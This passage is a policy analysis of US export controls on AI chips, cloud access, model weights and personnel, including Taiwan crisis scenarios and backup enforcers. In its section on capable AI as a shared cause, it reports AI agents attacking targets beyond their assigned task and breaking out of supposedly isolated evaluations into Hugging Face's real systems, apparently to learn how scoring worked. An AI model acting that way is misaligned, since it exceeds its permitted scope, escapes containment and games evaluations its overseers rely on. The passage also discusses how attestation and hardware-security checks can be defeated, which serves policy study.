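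Physical inspections and remote electronic checks have different weaknesses. Dummy servers, like those in the Super Micro indictment, might fool an inspector who counts boxes, but they have no genuine chip to sign a reply to a remote check. A copied key might fool the remote check, but an inspector would find the chip missing from its rack. If the Commerce Department required both, a smuggler would have to fool the inspector as well as the remote check.

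### A flaw that affected three makers

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a company called Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on confidential computing in Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek reports that attackers could also use keys from the attack to compromise confidential computing on Nvidia GPUs. The attack therefore affects products from three competing companies.

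Intel (2025) said the finding did not change its position that its technology's protections do not cover such physical attacks. Neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix, according to SC Media.

The attack requires physical access to the server, so a remote hacker or another cloud customer could not carry it out alone. A data-centre operator could, and confidential computing is supposed to remove the need for customers to trust the operator. The weakness therefore matters most when a developer runs its weights in a data centre it doesn't control.

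TEE.fail is less informative about location checks. The researchers attacked the central processors, not the GPU, and did not show that anyone could copy the key that would sign a GPU's reply. But a smuggler has the chip and can work on it for months, so a location check needs a key that withstands physical attack by the chip's owner.

Competitors share this weakness partly because they made the same compromise. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a trend towards designs that lose very little speed, even if they are less resistant to physical attack. Independent teams that faced the same difficulty ended up with similar weaknesses, as did the students who wrote anti-missile programs separately.

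New safeguards can inherit the weakness. *PAL\*M* (2026) proposes using confidential computing to prove facts about an AI model. It assumes that the H100 is trustworthy and explicitly excludes physical attacks. Those limits are reasonable for a research project, but anyone using the method to enforce a rule would need to check the assumption.

### Capable AI as a shared cause

Until recently, finding such flaws took scarce human experts, who could study only a few systems at a time. An AI system that can do this work can run in many copies, each examining a different company's network. Safeguards that share no supplier or code can then fail together, because the AI may find a different flaw in each. If human attackers work through their targets one by one, the first break-in may warn the other targets, but AI copies that attack every target on the same night would give no such warning.

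The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off, using only simulated targets. The model attacked targets outside its assigned task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under the company's own safety framework. Because of this designation, OpenAI limited access to the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

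In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation*, 2026).

None of these three incidents is a documented theft of frontier model weights. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored. That attack is still the most informative incident because the agents got past both their own isolation and a real company's defences. It does not show that AI can defeat the weight security of several leading developers at once.

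### Repairs, and controls that do not depend on software

Companies can use the same AI tools to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. They have the source code and can test their own systems openly, while an intruder has to avoid detection. Shared components can help, since a supplier that repairs a widely used program can protect all its customers with one update. Giving trusted testers early access to the strongest models may also give defenders a head start, as long as attackers have nothing comparable.

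Flaws in chips are harder to repair than flaws in cloud software. A cloud company can update its own software within days, but each chip's owner has to install a firmware update. Nvidia can revoke old firmware, so a smuggler's chip might fail its next attestation if the smuggler refused the update. No update can change the circuits in a chip that has already been sold. AI is therefore likely to help defenders more with isolation software and sign-in systems than with chip keys.

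Licensing and visas do not depend on software security. Even if someone has copied every key in a data centre, an exporter still needs a licence to ship chips to China, and a consular officer can still refuse a visa. These safeguards are independent backups against technical flaws, but only for the routes they cover, and neither prevents a hacker from copying weights over a network.

Officials need reliable records to enforce a licence requirement. If an intruder altered a data centre's customer files, an unlicensed sale would still be illegal, but BIS might never learn of it.

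## What would a Taiwan crisis do to each control?

A crisis over Taiwan could disrupt licensing and visas as well as the technical safeguards. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates contract chipmaking, produces Nvidia's AI chips, mostly on the island. China claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force.

### How much depends on Taiwan

Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chips vary with the definition of "advanced". Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that Taiwan had 62% of factory capacity for the most advanced logic chips, which perform calculations, in 2024. Mickle gives 90% of high-end chips in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's figure of 97%, which he says slightly overstates industry estimates. The higher figures are probably the better guide for AI chips, because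 Nvidia relies so heavily on TSMC.

TSMC now also makes chips in Arizona for Nvidia, Apple, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm, according to The Korea Times' *Trump heads to Arizona next week for high-stakes expansion* (2026). Its first factory there uses a 4-nanometre process, two generations behind the 2-nanometre process that TSMC brought into volume production in late 2025. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that a second Arizona factory is complete and should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC plans to begin equipping a third in September 2027. Even so, 13 of the nearly 20 factories and packaging plants that TSMC is developing are in Taiwan.

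An AI processor also needs advanced packaging, which joins it to memory and other chips. Mickle reports that the first Nvidia AI chips made in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for this step, so a blockade would have held them up too. The Tom's Hardware article *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US* describes an agreement to make one packaging component in New York State from the first half of 2028. The agreement does not cover the bonding, assembly and testing that follow.

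Bloomberg Economics expects chip stocks to run out within weeks of a blockade. A confidential report for the American chip industry, which Mickle saw, estimated that many of the biggest US technology companies could last several months, but it dates from 2022, before the surge in demand for AI chips. Neither estimate counts chips already installed in data centres, which would keep working.

### Quarantine, blockade and invasion

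In a customs quarantine, China's coast guard would require ships bound for Taiwan to file declarations with Chinese authorities, and inspect some of them. *How China Could Quarantine Taiwan*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, judges this more likely in the near term than a blockade or an invasion. Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, says in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) that a blockade is an act of war, whereas China could present a quarantine as law enforcement within its own country. He adds that China might cite breaches of its laws on making or exporting chips.

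| | Quarantine | Blockade | Invasion with US intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips leaving Taiwan | Possibly most, on Beijing's terms | None, if the blockade is complete | None, with possible damage to factories |
| US–China trade in Bloomberg Economics' model | 25% tariffs, in its "heightened tensions" scenario | 50% tariffs | Stops completely |
| Fall in world output in the first year | 0.2% in the same scenario | 5.3% | 9.6%, or about $10.6 trillion |
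| Fall in Chinese and US output | 0.6% and 0.2% | 8.9% and 3.2% | 11% and 6.6% |

The "heightened tensions" scenario only roughly matches a quarantine, since it also includes accidental clashes. In the two severe scenarios, Bloomberg Economics assumes that the crisis lasts a year and that industries using chips cut production in line with the shortage. It expects a real blockade to end much sooner, but idle factories might then need months to resume exports.

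CSIS ran 26 war games on a blockade of Taiwan. Each week, the players decided how to use their ships and aircraft, and a model calculated how many cargo ships reached Taiwan and how much electricity it could generate. If no ships get through, coal runs out by the ninth week and electricity falls to 20% of its normal level. Defense News (2025) notes that all manufacturing, including chipmaking, stops at that level. In one game with American convoys, electricity fell to 35% and recovered within 20 weeks, but more than a hundred merchant ships were lost.

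A quarantine could also cut off fuel. Two analysts cited by Fox News, Craig Singleton and Mark Montgomery, estimate that an "energy quarantine" could halve Taiwan's power generation within weeks and force a choice between powering hospitals and powering chipmakers. But Beijing might prefer to keep the factories open. In a scenario from the Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon*, Chinese forces hold live-fire exercises around the island while Xi Jinping personally assures TSMC's main customers and suppliers that their shipments are safe.

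### The Strait in early December 2026

China increased its military activity in the western Pacific in October and November 2026. *What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn’t* (Yang, 2026) attributes the increase to several overlapping operations. *中国軍100隻超が台湾周辺･西太平洋で｢領域拒否｣の軍事演習を展開* (2026), in the Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai, instead describes it as one unannounced exercise, larger than the drills China held around Taiwan in December 2025. Chinese forces also practised joining civilian ships into a floating bridge about 800 metres long for landing equipment. A security official called the drill routine, according to Antena 3's *Imagini din satelit dezvăluie că China testează o nouă metodă de debarcare*.

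Taiwan's defence ministry counted 30 Chinese aircraft on 27 November, the day before the island's local elections, and 26 of them crossed the middle of the Taiwan Strait (ABC Color, *Taiwán detecta un repunte de la actividad militar china*, 2026). The governing Democratic Progressive Party, which Beijing distrusts, won 10 of the 22 top local posts, up from five in 2022. Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*, thinks this result makes the party more likely to win the national elections in 2028.

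None of this shows that an attack is close. American officials have warned since 2021 that Xi wants his forces ready to take Taiwan by 2027, but Saxena (2026) argues in *China's Taiwan Tryst and The 2027 Question* that Beijing treats 2027 as a deadline for military capability, not a date for a campaign. In February, Bloomberg Economics judged that war was probably not imminent and that heightened tensions were the most likely of its scenarios.

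### Effects on the four controls

The war games and economic models cover only shipping, electricity, chips and output. The table therefore marks each step beyond these as documented (it has happened), modelled (it is a result or an assumption of a published estimate) or conjectured.

| Control | Could weaken it | Could strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Scarcity leaves fewer new chips to refuse (modelled); smuggling or seizure of existing chips increases (conjectured) | US–China trade stops (modelled, in a war) |
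| Cloud | Foreign data centres have less to lose by breaking US rules (conjectured) | Governments and favoured customers take up the capacity (conjectured) |
| Weight | China tries harder to steal models that it cannot train (conjectured) | Security agencies help developers to protect them (conjectured) |
| Personnel | Taiwanese engineers flee, or China recruits or coerces them (conjectured) | The United States admits fewer Chinese researchers (conjectured) |
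| Enforcement of all export rules | Officials have to write and enforce new wartime rules (documented for Russia in 2022; conjectured for Taiwan) | Allies restrict their own trade with China (modelled) |

**Chips.** A Taiwan crisis would reduce the supply of new chips that BIS can withhold from China. In Bloomberg Economics' models, advanced electronics production falls by 60% in a blockade, and by 75% outside China in a war. American companies would buy almost any AI chip that remained, so refusing a Chinese buyer a licence would make little difference. The control would matter mainly for chips already sold, where it is weakest. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls depend on someone being able to verify who uses a chip after its sale and detect its diversion, but do not provide either ability.

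A shortage would not necessarily make smuggling more profitable, because a smuggler earns the difference between two prices. Suppose a server costs $300,000 in Malaysia and sells for $400,000 in China. If both prices triple, the smuggler's gain rises from $100,000 to $300,000. If the Malaysian price triples but the Chinese price only doubles, the server is worth more in Malaysia and should stay there. Bloomberg Economics' war model gives some support to the second case, since in it China's factories face a 30% shortfall in chips and the rest of the world faces a much larger one. But the model covers manufacturing in general, and China's shortage of AI chips may be far worse.

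Higher chip prices benefit thieves and governments that seize chips, because they pay nothing for them. An invading army could take finished processors from TSMC's warehouses without deceiving an export official. It might also capture factories, though these would probably not run for long without foreign parts and maintenance. BIS's authority over chips made in Taiwan depends in practice on TSMC's cooperation, which would end if Beijing controlled the company. Bloomberg Economics suggests that Washington might then extend its export controls to Taiwan.

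*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the concentration of the supply chain as one reason governments can control AI chips. A few factories are easier to supervise than hundreds. This concentration is also the coupling factor, because one crisis could affect nearly every new AI chip.

A quarantine might leave production untouched and still give Beijing a say in who receives the chips. If Chinese officials inspected every cargo, they could delay deliveries to an American company until it lobbied for looser controls.

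**Cloud.** Once new chips became scarce, cloud companies would have to ration computing power. The US government has used the Defense Production Act to put its own orders ahead of a manufacturer's other customers, and it might claim data-centre capacity similarly. The November rule does not restrict Chinese renters in American data centres, but they would probably be among the first to lose access. A wartime ban on dealings with Chinese companies could end their access completely.

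If a Taiwan crisis stopped chip deliveries, suppliers could no longer threaten to withhold chips from data centres in Malaysia or Thailand that serve forbidden customers, which is their main way of deterring them. The operators could still face penalties or lose technical support, but a Chinese customer might offer enough to make the risk worthwhile. Host governments might also commandeer the machines, which would make them unavailable to Chinese developers and all other customers.

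**Weights.** In a chip shortage, a Chinese developer without enough chips to train a new model might still have enough to run a stolen one, so the weights of the best American models would be more valuable to it. A stolen copy could also stay useful for longer, because the shortage would make it harder for the owner to train a successor. Theft could become easier too, if an owner looking for spare capacity hurriedly copied its weights to clouds with poorer security.

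A crisis might finally prompt national-security agencies to give developers the help that RAND thought developers would need. But those agencies might also be busy dealing with the massive cyberattacks on Taiwan that Bloomberg Economics expects in an invasion.

**People.** Bloomberg Economics notes that engineers might be reluctant to work during a siege. Some would try to leave. The United States would have good reason to admit them quickly, but immigration officials would then have less time to check for connections to Chinese intelligence. Engineers who stayed could be pressured through their families, and American deemed-export rules would not protect them. Prosecutors' allegations about the theft of 2-nanometre secrets suggest that TSMC's staff are a target even in peacetime.

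Stricter visa rules could hurt China as well as help it. A ban on new Chinese researchers would keep them from learning American methods. If the government also expelled Chinese researchers already working at AI companies, they would take home what they knew.

**Enforcement.** After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the White House called chip executives about new limits on sales to Russia. A Taiwan crisis would probably produce a much larger set of rules against China, which BIS would have to enforce with the same overstretched staff. Its few overseas officers might have less time to inspect Malaysian data centres.

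Allies might help less than the economic models imply. Bloomberg Economics assumes that Japan, South Korea, Australia, the European Union and several other partners would put 25% tariffs on Chinese trade in a blockade and 50% tariffs in a war. That list includes none of the five countries that the November rule singled out, such as Singapore and Malaysia. At the CSIS event, the military analyst Jennifer Kavanagh doubted that the United States could easily assemble a coalition even among its allies, because the only effect of a blockade on many of them might be longer shipping routes.

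### Would the controls fail together?

A crisis could increase the harm from evasion without making any control less reliable. If adversaries make ten attempts a year and a control fails one time in ten, about one attempt succeeds. If a crisis doubles the number of attempts, about two succeed. Much of the danger to model weights comes from this kind of increase in attempts. A crisis would cause a common-cause failure in the strict sense only if it made several controls more likely to fail at each attempt, as it might if investigators were reassigned or officials rushed vetting.

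Some failures would also cause others. A blockade would stop the supply of chips, which would weaken the threat that makes foreign data centres obey the cloud control.

The case against calling a Taiwan crisis a common-cause failure is that governments might tighten several controls at once while China suffered too. The 2022 industry report estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would reduce output by 16% in China and 11% in the United States. Chinese companies also entered 2026 with far less AI hardware than the largest American ones, and that gap would hardly change if nobody could buy new chips. China could narrow it only as fast as its own factories produced AI chips, though Huawei's supply chain is largely domestic, so the company might keep producing while Nvidia waited for TSMC. The American lead could therefore last for some time even if the controls meant to protect it stopped working.

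A war would make tighter controls more likely, at least outside Taiwan, because trade between the United States and China would stop and a president would have strong political support for using emergency powers. But if China won and kept Taiwan's chip factories in working order, the chip control would lose much of its basis.

A quarantine of Taiwan would make the controls more likely to fail, though the failure would probably be mild. Trade would continue, and Washington would have fewer grounds for emergency measures. It might also offer to loosen controls in return for free passage, much as it suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange for rare earths.

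A long blockade looks most dangerous for the controls because chips would run severely short within weeks, BIS would have new duties, and Chinese companies could still do business in countries that had not taken sides. This judgement rests on the models' assumptions, and it would be wrong if Washington answered a blockade with the complete trade ban that Bloomberg Economics assumes only in a war.

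### Do chip controls affect the risk of a crisis?

Critics fear that the controls weaken Taiwan's "silicon shield". This is the idea that China will not attack an island whose chips it needs, and that the United States will defend it for the same reason. China has less to lose from a halt in TSMC's production if it already cannot buy the company's best AI chips, and it might even gain if the United States lost more. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says the controls appear to have made China redouble its investment in its own chip industry, which would further reduce its dependence on Taiwan if it succeeded.

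Supporters can answer that the controls slow the growth of China's military capabilities, and so make an invasion less likely to succeed. The controls also leave in place most of the reliance on Taiwanese chips that is thought to deter China from invading. Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo still depend on phone processors that TSMC makes for Qualcomm and MediaTek, and Bloomberg Economics expects a war to reduce China's output by more than a tenth despite years of chip controls.

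Both arguments assume that Beijing would weigh economic or military losses roughly as outsiders do. When American officials warned chip executives about Taiwan in 2021, the executives asked why Xi would damage his own economy. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, told them that countries would seize territory even if doing so damaged their economies. If he was right, the shield was never very strong, and the controls can't have weakened it much. Bloomberg Economics thinks China is most likely to invade if Beijing believes Taiwan is about to declare independence, which has little to do with who may buy AI chips.

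## Which controls have a backup that does not share their causes of failure?

In a Taiwan crisis, an overstretched BIS would need other enforcers to take over some of its cases. Former officials say this has already happened in peacetime. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reports that Commerce investigators turned to the FBI as smuggling cases stalled in their own department. According to NDTV Profit's *Washington Went Easy On Nvidia?*, one source told CBS that officials had cut back 50 to 60 investigations involving Nvidia chips after repeated meetings with the company's executives. A spokesperson for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called claims that Lutnick had interfered "completely false".

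If the former officials are right, the FBI was a working backup against inaction at BIS. It might still be useless against a change of policy in Washington or a dishonest chip supplier, so each possible backup needs checking against all three causes of failure.

### American enforcers

FBI agents can search premises and arrest people without waiting for BIS, and Justice Department prosecutors can bring charges. On 1 October 2026 the authorities arrested Greg Lui, who owns a technology company in California, on charges of smuggling AI servers worth more than $300 million to China. Prosecutors allege that he used false paperwork and shipped the servers through third countries. In the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI official credits the FBI's own investigation. The announcement also quotes Pentagon investigators and the head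 of enforcement at BIS, so the FBI probably had help.

Prosecutors still need a rule that the smuggler broke. The first count against Lui is conspiracy to violate the Export Control Reform Act, which also gives BIS its powers. In an earlier case, Operation Gatekeeper, prosecutors charged one defendant with conspiracy to smuggle goods instead, but the general smuggling law also covers only exports that break some other rule. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) notes that Trump signalled looser controls on the H200, one of the chips in that case, on the day the Justice Department announced the case. The defendants still faced charges for past shipments, but someone who later exported H200s with a licence would commit no crime.

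The FBI also depends on BIS for leads. A former law enforcement official told CBS that "Super Micro did not begin as an FBI case" but started with export enforcement officers. The case suggests that prosecutors can reach a supplier's senior managers, but criminal cases are few. In November the two departments counted 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*.

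Prosecutors cannot refuse a licence or add a company to the Entity List, and they can hinder the officials who have those powers. When the Justice Department took over the Megaspeed case, it asked Commerce to suspend its work. NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened* notes that Commerce could otherwise have pursued administrative measures, such as restricting the company's access to US technology.

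US customs officers can open and hold a shipment at an American port, but they never see chips that travel straight from Taiwan to Malaysia. They generally rely on BIS to tell them whether a product needs a licence, and there is no well-known case in which they stopped AI chips without BIS or the Justice Department.

The Treasury's sanctions office can freeze a foreign company's assets in the United States and bar Americans from dealing with it. That could cut a smuggler off from banks, but BIS, not the Treasury, decides who needs a licence to export chips. When the Treasury wanted to restrict remote access in November, it had to use a BIS rule. The president can direct the Treasury, customs and the Justice Department, so none of them is a dependable backup against a White House decision.

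### Police and customs in Asia

In August 2026 prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung charged nine people over servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 74 servers reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia, while another 56 never left Taiwan. If each server held eight chips, a common number, 592 B300s reached China. That is more than two and a half times the number needed to exceed the American limit on remote access.

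Prosecutors want one of the defendants, an Nvidia manager, jailed for five years for forgery and breach of trust, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*. These are offences under Taiwanese law, so the prosecutors could act without BIS. Such charges are useful against an employee who deceives a supplier, but less so if the supplier's directors know where the servers are going, because then nobody has deceived the company. Taiwan also has its own list of restricted buyers, and added the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC to it in June 2025.

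Taiwan's law also provides a foreign backup for the personnel controls. In December 2025, prosecutors there charged Tokyo Electron's local unit over the theft of TSMC's 2-nanometre secrets. CNA's *Taiwan charges Tokyo Electron’s Taiwan unit in TSMC trade secrets case* reports that they accused the unit of failing to take the steps needed to prevent the offence. Employers in Taiwan therefore have a reason to supervise new recruits whatever American law requires.

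Singapore's police acted even more independently. They opened an investigation of a group of local companies, separate from the Megaspeed inquiry, after an anonymous tip that did not come from a foreign government, according to Head Topics' *Singapore charges fifth person in Nvidia chips fraud case*. By mid-November 2026, prosecutors had charged five people and six companies. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case* reports that the main charges concern false statements to Dell, Super Micro and Asus about who would use the servers.

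Fraud law applies only when someone has lied. If the United States dropped its licence requirements, a buyer would have no reason to lie about a server's destination. If BIS kept the requirements but stopped enforcing them, suppliers might gradually stop asking about the destination, and a buyer would no longer need to lie. The Singaporean case is therefore good evidence that fraud law can serve as a backup when BIS fails to act, but only while suppliers keep asking the questions that American rules require.

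Since July 2025, Malaysian law has required a permit to send high-performance American AI chips out of the country. On 5 June 2026, customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport found 72 servers declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports a seizure of chips in 30 more servers.

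Malaysian law provides much less backup for the cloud control. Importers need no licence for AI chips, and data centres do not have to name their end users, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Asked about Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said "I cannot see what law that we need to use" if it bought chips for its own use in data centres, according to bdnews24's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

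### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Johari announced on 12 November that data centres would have to disclose their operators, their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. He has since said that the duty will cover only GPUs subject to US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*. Both countries' controls therefore depend on the American definition of a controlled chip. If BIS narrowed that definition, data centres would no longer have to disclose the excluded chips to Malaysian officials.

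The plan could still help if BIS stopped inspecting data centres. An official who knows that a company imported 2,000 GPUs can ask to see them. Electricity records are a poor substitute for inspecting the chips. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), citing an analysis by Tom's Hardware, reports that it is virtually impossible to work out the number of chips from power use alone. Johari did not say whether operators would have to report serial numbers, which an inspector would need to tell one chip from another.

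Finding out who uses the chips may be harder. In late November the ministry was still collecting information about Chinese customers, and an analyst warned that operators who rent out only space and power may not know who ultimately uses the machines in their buildings. A separate data-centre bill is due in parliament in 2027, if the government approves it.

Malaysia's willingness to act also depends on American policy. A Malaysian minister said in November that "we will comply" with whatever rules the relevant country sets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Data centres and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to the same article. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that the Commerce Department has warned of import restrictions against countries that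 tolerate evasion. If Washington withdrew that threat, Malaysia would have little reason to turn away Chinese customers.

Malaysia's investment agency also acted only after BIS did. It planned to advise data centres to refuse Megaspeed and the other companies, seven in all, once BIS had listed them, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*. Without the BIS listing, the agency would have had no list to send out.

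### Safeguards inside companies

A developer doesn't need permission from BIS to secure its weights, and it would keep securing them if the US government dropped every export rule, because it would still want to protect an expensive product. It depends more on its suppliers, since a dishonest cloud company that hosts the weights might let a thief reach them. OpenAI's discovery of the hidden recorder shows that a company can detect a suspected insider before the police do, though not necessarily one who is after the weights.

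Nvidia has something like a private cloud control. It requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of the services they offer. This could continue for a while if BIS were paralysed. But 49% is just under half, the share of a data centre's capacity that matters in BIS's disputed reading of its 2023 rule, which suggests that Nvidia chose the limit to comply with the rule. If so, it might not keep the limit without the rule. A dishonest manager at Nvidia could also ignore it.

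### Constraints that nobody has to enforce

A Chinese company that cannot buy or rent advanced chips could try to have them made in China. The factory would need lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon with light. The most advanced type uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells it. ASML needed about two decades and many specialised partners to bring the technology to market. The machines would be just as hard to copy if there were no export inspectors for a year.

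This difficulty backs up the chip control only against chips made in China, not against finished processors that someone smuggles or rents. Chinese factories can also make fairly advanced chips on older machines by exposing a layer several times, although this raises costs and ruins more chips. Engineers who leave a toolmaker may take know-how with them and shorten the delay, so the constraint depends partly on the personnel controls.

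The constraint also depends on the Dutch government not letting China buy a machine. In 2019 it declined to renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China. It acted under American pressure, but three years before BIS introduced its main chip rules. The Netherlands could keep refusing if Washington loosened its controls, though ASML would probably ask for the same freedom to sell as its American competitors.

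Japan has required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. South Korea has its own export controls and laws against the theft of industrial secrets, and two of the three main makers of the fast memory that AI processors need are based there. Both countries' powers rest on national law, so they would still work if BIS were paralysed. Like the Dutch powers, they protect mainly against the growth of China's chip industry.

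Experience is a weaker constraint. Engineers training a model on thousands of chips have to spot failing hardware and keep the calculation stable, and they learn much of this by doing it. China's leading developers already have that experience. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* mentions a paper in which a former OpenAI researcher claims to have forensic evidence that top Chinese models were trained on banned Nvidia chips. If the claim is true, those teams had the skills and needed only the hardware. Lack of experience would hold back a newcomer for longer, although it could hire experienced people.

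| Backup | If BIS did nothing | If Washington dropped its rules | If a supplier were dishonest | Action so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department and FBI | Could prosecute smugglers | No future offence to prosecute | Could prosecute the supplier | Lui case, with BIS involved |
| US customs | Could hold shipments at US ports | No rule to apply | Could catch false papers at US ports | No well-known case by itself |
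| Treasury | Could sanction foreign smugglers | Unlikely to act | Could sanction a foreign supplier | Shaped the November rule through BIS |
| Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Could refuse export licences | Could still refuse, under commercial pressure | Could still control machines and memory | Dutch refusal in 2019, under US pressure |
| Taiwan | Could prosecute fraud and restrict listed buyers | Could still use its own list | Could prosecute employees who deceived the company | Nine people charged |
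| Singapore | Could prosecute buyers who lied | Buyers would have no reason to lie | Little use if the supplier knew the truth | Fraud case after an anonymous tip |
| Malaysia | Could stop re-exports without a permit | Probably would not act | Could seize goods at the border | 72 servers seized |
| Developers' weight security | Would continue | Would continue | Weaker if the supplier hosts the weights | OpenAI found the recorder |

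Most of these backups would help if BIS were merely inactive. Far fewer would help if policy changed, because most American and Asian enforcers either answer to the president or act on conduct that people would have no reason to hide without American rules.

### Which causes link which controls?

The next table shows how strongly each of six causes of failure links each of the six pairs of controls. A link is strong if the cause would probably disable most of both controls. It is partial if the cause would weaken both, or disable one and part of the other. It is weak if at least one control would remain almost fully effective. These grades are judgements based on the evidence on each cause. The Taiwan column, which assumes a long blockade, is the least certain.

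| Pair | Agency and statute | Political decision | Same firms | Insiders | Technical weaknesses | Taiwan crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip–cloud | Strong: BIS runs both | Strong: one rule contains parts of both | Strong: sellers check for both | Partial: one manager might approve both | Weak: licences need no software | Strong: no new chips to withhold |
| Chip–weight | Weak: developers guard weights | Weak: company security continues | Weak: owners want weights kept secret | Weak: few jobs reach both | Partial: one chip key can serve both | Partial: more attempts at theft |
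| Chip–personnel | Partial: BIS handles deemed exports | Partial: visas need a separate decision | Weak: different staff do the checks | Partial: stolen designs help chipmakers | Weak: visas and licences need no software | Partial: engineers flee or face coercion |
| Cloud–weight | Weak: developers guard weights | Weak: company security continues | Partial: clouds host weights | Partial: an administrator might reach both | Strong: one sign-in system may guard both | Partial: hurried moves to new clouds |
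| Cloud–personnel | Partial: BIS handles deemed exports | Partial: visas need a separate decision | Weak: different staff do the checks | Weak: few jobs reach both | Weak: visas need no software | Partial: hurried checks on both |
| Weight–personnel | Weak: BIS has little part in weight security | Weak: theft remains a crime | Partial: one employer applies both | Strong: one engineer may hold both | Partial: intruders may copy weights and methods | Partial: more attempts, hurried vetting |

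On these grades, chip and cloud controls are the most closely linked pair. They have four strong links, while no other pair has more than one, so they would still have the most if any two of the four were downgraded to partial. But the link to examine first depends on the cause of failure. A government worried mainly about spies inside AI companies should start with the link between weights and know-how, and one worried about hackers should start with clouds that host weights.

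Chip and cloud controls are the most closely linked, but losing both is little worse than losing one because rented chips can replace smuggled ones. They therefore provide a single backup for weight security, which works only if both hold.

Of the four kinds of control, weight security depends least on BIS. Visas and trade-secret law are just as independent of the bureau, but personnel controls also rely on deemed-export licences, which BIS issues. What happens at BIS still affects weight security, because its hardware backup depends almost entirely on the bureau.

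### BIS paralysed for a year

Suppose BIS stops work for a year from 1 January 2027. Its rules stay in force, but nobody issues licences, inspects foreign sites, adds companies to the Entity List or imposes fines. In fiscal 2025, besides its 1,840 checks on foreign buyers, the bureau completed 53 administrative cases, issued 455 warning letters and 29 denial orders, and made 705 detentions and 232 seizures, according to Mondaq. Those figures cover all dual-use products, so only part of the lost enforcement would involve AI chips.

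The chip control would at first become stricter, as it already does when licensing slows. New lawful sales of H200s to China and many sales to Southeast Asia would stop. Large suppliers would probably keep checking their customers, because the government generally has five years to seek penalties for a violation. But smugglers do not apply for licences, and the FBI would have fewer leads for finding them.

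The nearest real test of a backup is the halt in Entity List additions, which lasted about thirteen and a half months. CBS News found that the last year-long gap was in 2008. A later CBS report puts the recent halt at 18 months, which does not fit the dates of the listings. During the halt, American, Taiwanese, Singaporean and Malaysian authorities all made arrests, brought charges or seized servers. But BIS was still fining companies and checking buyers, so a full paralysis of the agency would be a harder test.

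These other enforcers probably stopped only a small part of the traffic. The Taiwanese and Malaysian seizures amount to 158 servers, or about 1,260 chips at eight chips each. Epoch AI estimates, as cited by CBS News, that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025. Even at the low end of that range, the seizures equal less than 1% of a year's smuggling. There were other seizures, and prosecutions also deter people, but the comparison suggests foreign police could not replace BIS.

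The cloud control would come closest to failing. Data centres with large Chinese customers need a licence by 17 February 2027, and BIS would issue no new ones. Cautious operators without a licence would drop those customers. But an operator that ignored the deadline would face no BIS inspection, and Malaysia and Singapore have no general law against renting chips to Chinese companies. More operators would probably take the risk as the year went on and nobody was penalised.

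Some personnel controls would still work. Consular officers would still interview visa applicants, and companies and prosecutors could still pursue people who stole trade secrets. An employer who needed a deemed-export licence for a foreign engineer would have to keep the engineer off controlled work, but would run little risk by ignoring the licence requirement.

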